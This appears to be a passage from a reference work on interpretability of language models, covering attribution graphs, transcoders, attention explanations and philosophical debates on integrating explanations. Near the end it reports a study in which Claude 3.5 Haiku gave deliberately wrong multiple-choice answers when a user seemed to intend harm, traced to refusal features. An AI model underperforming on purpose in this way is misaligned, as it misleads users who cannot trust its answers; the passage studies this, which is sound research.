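Sparsely connected CLTs provide further evidence that the learned features can miss what a network uses. In these CLTs, only a small, fixed set of earlier features, limited during training, can influence each feature. If a network's later computation depended on whether a text is about an animal, ideally a single connection from an "animal" feature would show this. A dictionary that split this feature into "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and other animals would need a separate connection from each, possibly hundreds in total. An early experiment on a model with 70 million parameters found cases in which splitting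 hid the direction that mattered for the computation. The evidence is weak, because reconstruction was poor and many features in those dictionaries had stopped activating.

Joining several dictionaries would not obviously help with feature splitting. SAEs also split features, so an integrated description could end up with two sets of overly specific features. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchical dictionary, with general and specific features side by side.

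### How well interventions match the graphs

To test how accurately the graphs describe the original network, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. In a related test on an image generator, *DifFRACT* reports comparable fidelity for separate transcoders.

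A correlation of 0.72 is fairly good, but it compares the order of the effects, not their sizes. It also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, because influence has no sign. Freezing attention makes the direct effects nearly certain to match, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

A second test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers made the same change to both at one token and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two resulting changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. For two vectors of equal length,

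normalized squared error = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity) = 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4

so the figures are what one would get if the replacement model's response had the right size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the true one.

The discrepancies grow over later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the error in size, since the original network rescales its stream after a change and the replacement model does not. A larger CLT reconstructs activations better without being more faithful by this measure, which is another reason not to treat small reconstruction errors as evidence of a correct mechanism.

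Separate transcoders were about as accurate as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in direction. Their error was smaller after one layer, but for the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers. If merging steps generally made CLTs much less faithful, the difference would probably be clearer, although an average over many changes could easily hide a few badly merged paths.

The case studies look better than these averages. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's features for Texas and activated features for California that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had grouped and labeled the features before measuring any effects, so they could not have fitted the groups to the result. They regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, partly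 because fixing the earlier layers as they do cannot produce such effects artificially. The experiment supports the claim that Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but not every edge in the graph, and the averages suggest that many edges are inaccurate in detail.

These are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find the share hard to quantify precisely. Even in those cases, the findings they highlight cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter estimate dates from March 2025 and applies to one model, and a graph that gives no insight may be too complicated rather than wrong. Still, a researcher cannot assume that building a graph for a new prompt will explain the model's behavior.

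### Which requirements a graph meets

Measured against the six requirements for an integrated explanation, this evidence gives a mixed result:

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one behavior | Met | Each graph explains chosen outputs on one prompt |
| Use one unit | Met | Direct contributions to an output are in logits |
| Count each path once | Met within the replacement model | The CLT may merge two steps of the original network into one |
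| Say where causes interact | Mostly not met | Effects on attention are missing, and so are suppressed features unless someone adds them |
| State how much is unexplained | Partly met | Error nodes register only failures to reconstruct MLP outputs |
| Predict a new intervention | Partly met | Predictions are reasonable over a few layers and poor over many |

Whether the graph fully meets the last requirement also depends on which models count as the partial models. If they are models of single layers, the graph adds something, because a transcoder for one layer cannot predict effects that pass through the next five. If they are an SAE, a transcoder and a crosscoder, the graph cannot meet the requirement, because it uses only one dictionary.

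Mitchell's argument from idealized models fits the first reading better. The partial models in that argument describe different causes, and the MLPs of different layers are different causes of an output. An SAE and a crosscoder on the residual stream mostly describe the same thing in two ways. Leaving them out of the graph is a failure of integration only if they reveal a cause that the graph lacks, as they might if the CLT has merged two steps. Leaving out attention is a more serious fault because attention is a separate cause in every transformer.

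## The view that several dictionaries should be joined in one graph

If a graph built from one dictionary leaves out a cause, a researcher can try to add it from another dictionary. For example, a CLT could supply the features for the MLPs and an SAE the features for the attention heads. In this reference, a mixed graph is an attribution graph whose feature nodes come from more than one kind of dictionary. Researchers have built mixed graphs mostly to explain attention, which Ameisen and colleagues take as given.

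### Early combinations

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues put SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of small language models. They estimated how features at all three sites affected one another and the output, and they gave the SAEs' errors their own nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues later did with the CLT's. An SAE does not model the MLP that follows it, so they had to use a linear approximation for these estimates. A summary of the work by IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, notes that this kind of approximation can miss interactions among several features.

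In May 2024, Xuyang Ge and colleagues combined two kinds of dictionary, using transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. With the attention patterns held fixed, this made every contribution exactly linear. They analyzed the attention patterns separately, by looking for pairs of features that made a head attend from one token to another.

### Why a head attends to a token

Kamath and colleagues developed the idea of feature pairs much further in July 2025. They wanted attribution graphs to also show which attention heads carry each edge and why those heads attend where they do.

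A head computes a score for each pair of tokens. One token, the query, is where the information would arrive, and the other, the key, is where it would come from. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens, and W is a matrix that training has fixed for this head, then

score = x_q · W x_k

A dictionary trained on the residual stream describes each of these streams as a sum of active features, a constant and an error. Substituting both sums and multiplying out gives

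score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms that involve a constant or an error

where i runs over the features active at the query and j over those active at the key, a is a feature's activation and v its output direction. Together, the terms add up exactly to the score.

One of the paper's prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two kinds of pairs stand out in the scores. Features for "Mary" at the query pair with features for "the token after Mary" at the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The cross terms contribute little. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

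| Feature at the query | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The total is 5.2, and nearly all of it comes from two pairs of features that work independently. Contributions are additive across pairs but not across single features.

The example bears on Mitchell's claim that integration follows no algorithm when causes interact, although this application is again the reference's own. Interaction makes up almost all of the score, yet the same formula divides the score for every prompt and every head of this type. So interaction alone does not force researchers to work case by case.

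The formula explains a single score, but the attention pattern depends on the scores of all the tokens the head could attend to. The head raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If "Sue" scores 5.2 and the only alternative scores 3.2, the head gives "Sue" 88 percent of its attention. A feature that raised both scores by 2 would be among the largest contributors to the score for "Sue" but would not change the head's attention. A feature that raised only the alternative's score by 4 would reduce the share of "Sue" to 12 percent. An explanation may therefore have to include why the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for all tokens, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

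Many models also use a position encoding that makes W depend on the tokens' positions. Part of the score then depends on information that is not in the residual stream, so no feature represents it.

### Which heads carry an edge

Knowing why a head attended to "Sue" is useful only if that head mattered for the output. This is hard to establish in a graph built on transcoders, because an edge may connect features that are many layers apart. At every layer in between, the signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through any of the heads. With H heads per layer and L layers, the number of possible routes is

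(1 + H)^L

With 16 heads and five layers, there are about 1.4 million possible routes, not counting the different tokens at which a route could stop on the way. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

The solution Kamath and colleagues chose is called checkpointing. They place features so densely that no edge can run through two heads in succession. An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts: one through the attention heads, one through the MLP, and one straight along the residual stream. The part through the heads is

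Σₕ aₛ aₜ (vₜ · OₕVₕ vₛ) × attentionₕ

for a source feature s and a target feature t. The matrices Vₕ and Oₕ determine what head h copies, and attentionₕ is the weight with which it attends from the target's token to the source's. Each head's term in this sum is its head loading for the edge. If one head has a loading of 0.8 and the rest have almost nothing, a researcher knows whose attention scores to look up.

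### Where to put the checkpoints

Kamath and colleagues experimented with several strategies:

- **Multi-token transcoders** stand in for attention layers. Each feature reads from one token and writes to another, and a fixed weighted combination of the layer's own attention patterns carries it between them.
- **Attention-output SAEs beside a CLT** divide the work by type of layer: the SAEs describe what the heads write and the CLT what the MLPs write.
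- **Residual-stream SAEs alone** describe the whole stream after every layer, and weakly causal crosscoders could take their place.

Combining attention-output SAEs with a CLT gives a mixed graph in the full sense. But Kamath and colleagues adopted residual-stream SAEs, because with the other two strategies errors accumulated in the stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

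After 15 layers, the residual stream contains 30 outputs, 15 from attention layers and 15 from MLPs. If a separate dictionary entry has to account for each output, each leaves its own error, and a feature that reads the stream at this depth gets input from all 30 outputs and their errors. An SAE trained on the stream itself describes the whole sum again after every layer and leaves one error each time.

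To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues gave up linear attribution through the MLPs, which was part of what made the team's graphs of MLPs attractive. The strength of a connection again depends on the prompt, as it did for the Polish and English surnames, and they accept the risk that some attributions will be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt they came from.

In the work on the original attribution graphs, joining two kinds of dictionary explained less than using one kind at every layer. This is probably the most important result for anyone who wants to join dictionaries. The adopted graph still integrates different causes, since it combines SAE features with the weights of the heads, but it uses only one kind of dictionary. The mixed graph failed because its reconstruction errors were too large, so dictionaries with smaller errors might make it usable.

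The same group had noticed another problem earlier in 2025, which smaller errors would not solve. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes adding attention-output SAEs to CLT graphs. The added nodes showed the layer and token at which each attention step happened, whereas an edge in a CLT graph combines all the routes. The result was "moderately useful" but less so than the group had expected, because the new features often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The new features also did not explain the attention patterns. Training the attention and MLP dictionaries in a cross-layer form made the graphs somewhat simpler. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a second dictionary can add many nodes and little information.

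Researchers who trained multi-token transcoders found them more informative than attention-output SAEs, because each feature shows both where information comes from and where it goes. One of the 100,000 features they trained on a layer of an 18-layer model attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When they allowed each feature to use only one attention head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Information that belongs together seems to travel through several heads at once, which researchers call attention superposition. However, a multi-token transcoder uses the original heads' attention patterns, so it cannot explain those patterns.

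### Aunt Sally

The clearest demonstration of the method Kamath and colleagues adopted uses a prompt that ends in a repetition: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The older kind of graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" directly to the output. This edge correctly shows that the model copied "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than another in the prompt.

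Head loadings and attention scores give a two-step explanation. On the first "Sally", a small group of heads attends to the previous word and records that it was "Aunt". Their scores come mostly from pairs in which the query has a feature for first names and the key has a feature for titles before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." On the second "Aunt", another small group of heads attends back to "Sally" and copies it. These heads combine a heuristic that favors any name with one that favors names of aunts and uncles. "Sally" fits the second heuristic because the first step recorded that "Aunt" came before it.

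Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by weakening the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the first "Sally". They did this only when calculating the attention scores, and only for the heads with high loadings, so what those heads would copy from "Sally" stayed the same. After this change, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts.

A graph with frozen attention patterns would have predicted no change, because the experiment did not change what the heads copy. The result therefore meets the requirement that an integrated explanation predict something new. The explanation still omits position. If a text mentioned several people with titles, the heads on "Sally" would have to find the nearest title, and Kamath and colleagues did not investigate how the heads do this.

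### Choosing an answer

Ameisen and colleagues had found their graphs useless for some prompts, including multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. The older graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options, which again shows only that the model copied the letter.

The attention scores show that the heads carrying the answer attend to option B because features for "correct answer" are active on its tokens. Part of the score comes from the constant on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the current token is. They do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options.

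To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and in some runs added them to the tokens of option A or C. They report that the effects on Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism. But the explanation does not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not follow the path any further.

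### Yellow and red bananas

In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku a yes-or-no question, "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from the token "banana", much of it from generic features for nouns. The inputs differed a little between the two prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one prompt activated the "plausible" feature and the other activated the "discordant" feature.

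Different attention heads carried the edge in the two prompts. Kamath and colleagues call the set that carried it in the yellow prompt concordance heads and the set that carried it in the red prompt discordance heads. Features for yellow at the query and "banana" at the key together raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while features for red and "banana" had the opposite effect. The heads that attend to "banana" then convert the information at that token into a "plausible" or a "discordant" feature.

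This case is a better argument for integration than the Sally prompt, where a reader could have guessed most of the explanation. Here, nearly the same features on "banana" led to both answers, so a list of features would not have explained why the answers differed. A list of heads would have shown that different heads were active, but not what activated them.

On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only in the query input to the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and even moderate changes switched the answer to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and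 colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one failed check is enough for a "No".

The same heads seem to check sums. When Kamath and colleagues asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attended from "23" to "5". When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the discordance heads attended instead. The query feature involved was for numbers 5 apart. Again, there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum before checking it.

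The eigenvalues of W provide supporting evidence that does not depend on any dictionary, so it would hold even if every SAE feature were badly labeled. They tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that a head's score rises when query and key agree along some direction, and a negative one means that it falls. This is what one would expect of heads that respond to a match or a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues still call their conclusion preliminary, because they do not yet know which other properties these heads can check.

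### Complete replacement models

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has extended the mixed graph by adding a separate dictionary for attention. Jermyn and colleagues had tried something similar, training a layer of many simple attention heads to imitate a real attention layer. They got some interpretable heads but could not get the training to work well, and concluded that the approach was probably feasible but not easy.

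He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made a version of it work. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, replaces the heads of a layer with thousands of units. Each unit reads a single number vⱼ from the stream at every token j, and combines these numbers using its attention weights:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

It then writes to the stream at token i along one fixed direction, with strength zᵢ. Only the units with the largest z at a token write. Training makes their combined output match that of the original attention layer, as a transcoder is trained to match an MLP. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 units, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000 units, with 128 active.

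On the prompt "36+62=", for example, three Lorsa units in Llama together fetch the number 36. One attends to first operands between 27 and 43, a second to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 similarly. An ordinary description of the heads would show that they attend to the two numbers, but not that they pass on each number as overlapping pieces of information.

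He and colleagues also compared Lorsa units with the features of attention-output SAEs on an automated test of how well a description predicts activity. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia, worse in three and about equally well in 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa units corresponded to behavior spread over several of the original heads. Methods that tie each feature to one head, as *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does in a model that matches images with text, have to split up such behavior, although they make it obvious which head is responsible for each feature.

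The roughly 6,000 Lorsa units in a Pythia layer share 96 ways of computing attention, with 64 units using each, because giving each unit its own small version made the imitation much worse. An explanation of why one unit attends to a token therefore also applies to 63 others, which may have little else in common with it. Most of the units also never became active in training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to attention outputs occupying only a few of the available dimensions, and reports far fewer unused units when training starts from directions within those dimensions.

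In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced complete replacement models, which use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for the attention layers. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report that the website Neuronpedia began offering graphs that combine the two in April, for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. Their example redraws the graph for the prompt about Dallas and Austin, with triangles for attention units and circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows the features and pairs of features that contributed most to that unit's attention.

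In principle, these mixed graphs meet more of the six requirements than any graph from a single dictionary. They show what the MLPs compute, what attention moves, and which pairs of causes determine where attention moves it. However, every layer now contributes two imitations and two errors, the problem that led Kamath and colleagues to abandon their own mixed graph. A redrawn graph of a familiar prompt does not show whether OpenMOSS has avoided this problem.

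A high replacement score would not settle the matter either. Zhuo and colleagues found that one of their CLTs had the second-highest replacement score of four despite the worst reconstruction, because it used 452 active features per token where others used 360, which gave it more paths around the error nodes. Adding attention units to a graph could raise the score in the same way, but the new error nodes would lower it. Comparing the score with that of a graph without attention units is therefore of little use.

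Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend testing replacement models more strictly, by running the replacement without corrections, comparing its predictions with the original's, and checking that changes to one have the same effects as changes to the other. This test is harder for a complete replacement model to pass than for the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues, which kept the real attention heads and still passed only about half the time.

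An error analysis by He and colleagues gives another reason for caution about adding more dictionaries. Where a Lorsa reconstructs a token badly, an SAE trained on the same attention layer tends to do so too, and their errors point in similar directions. Each dictionary would then capture little of what the other misses.

### Simplifying the model's attention

One can also simplify the attention itself instead of describing it more fully. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained finished language models with a switch on every link between two tokens in every head. The training minimizes the expected number of open links while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a chosen target. The original loss was 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.25 for OLMo-7B, and the targets were 3.50 and 2.29, so the models became very slightly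 worse. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 percent of its links and OLMo 0.44 percent.

Fewer links led to simpler explanations. On a task where GPT-2 copies a letter from an earlier sequence, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right letter. In the sparse version they needed nine, most of which attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across several tasks, including prompts like the one about Alice and Bob, explaining the sparse models took between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads.

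They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which heads carried the edges of ten attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of an average edge. Analyzing one graph took minutes instead of hours because they could skip closed links, which have exactly zero effect.

Draye and colleagues measured a head's share of an edge by blocking the head and seeing how much of the edge disappeared, instead of using checkpoints. This avoids listing millions of paths, but it can count some of them more than once. Suppose an edge has a strength of 1.0, of which 0.7 passes through head A alone and 0.3 through head A and then head B. Blocking A removes 1.0 and blocking B removes 0.3, so the shares add up to 1.3. The problem should be smaller in a sparse model, where long chains of heads are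 presumably rarer, but the measure still doesn't meet the requirement to count each path once.

Draye and colleagues' main example is "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". In the sparse model, five attention heads working in parallel carry 80 percent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer. In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to carry that share. Draye and colleagues consider their findings consistent with those of Kamath and colleagues, who had studied a French version of the prompt in Haiku, but the agreement is loose. In Haiku, weakening features for "opposite" at the query made the model give synonyms of "small" instead of the word for "large". In the sparse GPT-2, features for "opposite" acted mainly at the key, so the two models may well solve the problem differently.

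A similar doubt applies to the sparse model and the model it came from. Training kept the predictions nearly the same but, as intended, reorganized how the model produces them. If nine heads now do what 61 did before, explaining the nine does not explain the original model. That is no problem for someone who plans to use the sparse model from then on, but someone who wants to know why the original model gave a certain answer gets an explanation of an easier case. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead looks for the signals that cause attention in a single run of the original model, without replacing any of its parts.

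*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way to connect a simplified model with the original. The researchers train a new model in which most weights are zero, along with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. During training, the researchers also run hybrids that use one model's activations up to some point and continue in the other, and they penalize any departure from the dense model's predictions. This trains the sparse model to match the dense one at many intermediate points as well as in its output, so a researcher can check an explanation of one against the other.

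## The view that integration is sometimes impossible or not worth its cost

Joining dictionaries takes work, and when Kamath and colleagues tried it, reconstruction errors came to dominate their graphs. An alternative would be to leave the descriptions separate unless there is a good reason to join them. Deulofeu and Suárez defend a similar policy for biology. They agree with Mitchell that much of biology needs integration, but deny that scientists should always aim for it.

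They claim that integration can be undesirable, because a combined explanation may be worse than a simpler one, and that it can be unattainable, because some systems have no lower-level causes to integrate. The first claim could be true even if scientists could integrate everything.

### Stem cells

Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into specialized cells. Most researchers who study them run experiments to find the molecules that give the cells these abilities, partly so that they can manipulate the cells for medical purposes. A smaller group builds mathematical models that represent a cell as a random network, with nodes that stand for genes and their products. The cell's state is the pattern of activity across the nodes. The modelers interpret a robust pattern as a cell renewing itself and a partly random pattern as a cell becoming specialized. They can then predict, for instance,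 when a cell will permanently lose its ability to become many other types. The models don't include any particular molecules.

Fagan (2016), in *Stem cells and systems models*, argues that the two groups communicate poorly because they have different standards of explanation. The modelers want general laws that yield predictions, while the experimenters want a mechanism described in enough detail that they can intervene in it. In a 2013 talk, Fagan had criticized the modelers for assuming that a mathematical theory would be enough, without considering what kind of explanation stem cell biologists wanted. Deulofeu and Suárez conclude that nobody can integrate the two approaches unless one group gives up its view of explanation.

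This conclusion is stronger than the case supports. Fagan also proposes a way to reconcile the two approaches, and *Systems biology and mechanistic explanation* (Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, 2017) lists Fagan among the philosophers who favor explanatory integration. Some modelers want it too. In *Theory of cell fate* (2019), Casey, Stumpf and MacArthur expected theory and experiment to become ever more closely integrated. MacArthur was still arguing for this four years later in *Stem cell biology needs a theory* (2023), so progress may have been slow, but that is not evidence that integration is impossible.

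*Spark or Sound* (2026) applies Fagan's diagnosis to a dispute about nerve signals, which most researchers explain electrically and a minority explain as something like sound waves. It also treats the gap between the two standards of explanation as one scientists can work to bridge.

### Broken bones

The other case is models of bone fracture, which the philosophers Robert Batterman and Sara Green discussed in 2021. At the largest scale, modelers can treat bone as uniform. At a middle scale, bone has two tissues, a stiff one made of concentric cylinders and a spongy one made of a network of small struts. The density and structure of these tissues vary with age and osteoporosis, so a model at this scale can explain why some bones break more easily.

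At the scale of nanometers, bone consists of sheets of crystals, collagen and water. Models at that scale give everyone the same bone density, so they cannot distinguish a fragile bone from a healthy one. Deulofeu and Suárez argue that adding this detail would spoil the explanation, because an explanation that contains irrelevant information no longer explains. That seems too strong, because irrelevant detail makes an explanation longer and harder to use but doesn't make the relevant part false.

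The case shows that one scale can be enough, but it is less clear how common such cases are. Deulofeu and Suárez themselves mention a possible counterexample, in which some researchers who model the heart's electrical activity say they have to consider ions and the whole organ together. *The entanglement of individuation and explanation in the discovery of xenogastrulation* (2025) describes how biologists who discovered a new developmental defect reasoned about mechanical forces at a middle scale and about genes and molecules in the same investigation.

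Attribution graphs provide a rough parallel to the bone case. In the acronym example, grouping the features for "Digital" discarded only detail that did not help explain "DAG". However, the bone argument is about scale, and SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all describe a network at roughly the same scale, so a researcher can't justify leaving one of them out as too fine-grained.

### Systems that may rule out integration

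Defenders of Mitchell could reply that even abstract models depend on some information about the parts. A random network describes stem cells only because the modelers interpret its nodes as genes. Without that interpretation, the same equations could describe almost anything. Deulofeu and Suárez consider this reply and think Mitchell would have to base it on a claim about the world, namely that the parts and the whole both contribute causes, so an explanation has to combine them.

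Mitchell's account of complex systems makes such a claim. In work from 2008, Mitchell distinguishes three types of system, which are separate from the three kinds of integration:

| Type of system | What determines its behavior | Example | How to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | The parts, taken together | A roundworm's sitting behavior, which Mitchell attributes to one mutated gene | Study the parts |
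| Composite component | The parts and their organization | Lactose metabolism, which depends on one gene and the genes that regulate it | Study the parts and how the organization constrains them |
| Composite integrative | The parts, and effects of the whole on the parts | A honeybee colony, whose needs affect which genes are active in individual bees | Combine knowledge of the parts with knowledge of the whole |

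Deulofeu and Suárez argue that some systems fit none of these types because only the whole acts as a cause. They note that one mathematical network model can describe systems as different as ecosystems, tornadoes and the World Wide Web. Such a model treats the parts as bare nodes, and researchers derive its predictions from how the nodes are connected. Deulofeu and Suárez infer that the system's organization governs what the parts do, and that the parts make up the system but have no causal role of their own. If so, an explanation would have no lower-level causes to include.

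This inference is doubtful. Suppose a food web survives the loss of most species because a few species have many links to the others. Food webs with entirely different species might survive for the same reason, so the pattern doesn't depend on which species they contain. But the links consist of animals eating plants and one another, and removing one of the well-connected species could make the web collapse. The parts still have effects, although many other parts could have produced the same effects. Deulofeu and Suárez describe this section of their article as schematic and in need of development.

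The argument is even less convincing for a transformer, at least when the model produces a single token. Lower-level causes are always available, because every step of the calculation depends on particular weights and activations, and a researcher can change any activation and measure the result.

Mitchell's own types raise a more difficult problem for the attempt to apply integrative pluralism to language models. With attention frozen, the direct contributions of the MLPs to a logit simply add up, as in an aggregative system. With attention running, it also matters how the parts are connected, which makes the model look like a composite component system. But information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so nothing in the calculation of one token closely resembles a colony's effect on its bees. Feedback of that sort appears only when the model writes several tokens and reads its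 own output. (This classification is the reference's own.)

According to Deulofeu and Suárez, Mitchell developed integrative pluralism mainly for composite integrative systems. If so, the answer "Bob" is not the sort of case Mitchell had in mind. But the argument from idealized models would still apply, because it requires only that several causes contribute to one event and may affect each other.

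### Approaches that divide up causes differently

The philosopher Helen Longino gives another reason to doubt that scientists can always integrate their models. In *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), Longino compares several approaches to aggression and sexual orientation, including behavioral genetics, neurobiology and research on family environments. Each approach measures some causes and leaves out the others or holds them fixed, much like Mitchell's idealized models. But Longino argues that the approaches also divide up the possible causes differently, so their results can't be combined into a single picture.

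Suppose that irritability is partly inherited, that irritable children provoke harsher discipline, and that harsh discipline makes them more aggressive. Identical twins would provoke more similar discipline than fraternal twins, so a standard twin study would classify much of the effect of discipline as genetic. A study of parenting would classify the same effect as environmental. Each study may be correct by its own definitions, but adding their results would count one influence twice.

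The SAE and the transcoder in the earlier example also divided the same contribution in different ways, but a table could connect them because both described vectors in the same residual stream. Researchers who study aggression have no comparable record of everything that happened in a child's life. Longino's problem is therefore less serious for two dictionaries trained on the same network.

The problem is more serious for a crosscoder that compares two models. It sorts features by whether one or both models have them, whereas a transcoder helps show what caused one model's output. Similarly, in the study of behavior, explaining why people differ in aggression does not explain why one person hit another.

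### Mitchell's pragmatic reply

Mitchell can accept many of these cases by saying that scientists need to integrate only as much as their question requires. Mitchell says in the 2023 article that representations "need to capture only those causal features that are relevant or salient" to what scientists want to understand or do. By this standard, researchers who leave the nanometer scale out of their explanation of fractures have done nothing wrong. Deulofeu and Suárez anticipate this reply, as well as the reply that scientists can refine conflicting models together.

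The reply could make integrative pluralism trivial, since nobody would object to integrating models when a question requires it. Researchers could also avoid the demand to integrate by narrowing their questions. For example, someone who had only the attribution graph for the cosine prompt could say that others should explain why Haiku attended to the user's suggested answer. This would be very close to Sherman's separate levels of analysis, which Mitchell rejects.

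However, choosing a question doesn't let researchers choose what a correct answer has to include. Haiku's repetition of the name "Sally" depended on its attention scores, so a graph that takes those scores as given can't fully explain it. This would be true even if every researcher preferred simpler graphs.

The pragmatic version still requires consistency. Suppose one team concludes that the layer 12 MLP was the first to retrieve the name Bob at the final token, while another finds that removing the name from that token's residual stream after layer 5 changes the answer. The teams have reason to find out which of them made a mistake, even if they have no reason to build a joint explanation.

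The reply makes Mitchell's thesis less general. Her broader claim was that complex systems call for integration because of what they are like. If the need for integration depends on the question, the claim becomes an estimate of how many worthwhile questions need more than one model, and that estimate could differ between beehives and language models. Deulofeu and Suárez object that a purely pragmatic reading doesn't fit Mitchell's emphasis on the complexity of the world. They seem to be right, but the weaker thesis is easier to defend. *Explanation in biology* similarly holds that the aims of different groups of scientists determine whether their explanations compete or complement each other.

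### Questions that need one dictionary

Suppose one team uses a crosscoder to find out what fine-tuning changed in a model, and another uses transcoders to trace why the fine-tuned model wrote "Bob". A feature for the name Bob might be the main cause of the answer but not appear among the changes, because the base model has it too. The first team might also find a striking new feature that is inactive on this prompt. These findings would be compatible, and each team could answer its question without the other's dictionary.

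Some questions do require integration, such as why a fine-tuned model refuses a request that the original model answers. Suppose a feature present in both models adds 1.0 to the refusal logit in the original model and 4.0 in the fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning strengthened a connection to a later layer. A crosscoder would list the feature as shared. A transcoder trained on the fine-tuned model could help trace the 4.0, but would not show that 3.0 of it was new. To explain the difference, researchers would have to match features between the models and trace each feature's contribution in both.

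The choice of dictionary does not determine which question researchers ask. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used crosscoder features to study one behavior of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They found that refusal features on the attending token interacted with harm features on the tokens the attention heads could attend to, which reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

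These preliminary results suggest that one dictionary, combined with the weights of the attention heads, was enough to find a cause that the researchers could control. A transcoder might help explain how the refusal feature became active, but it would add little for someone who only wanted to know whether that feature caused most of the wrong answers.

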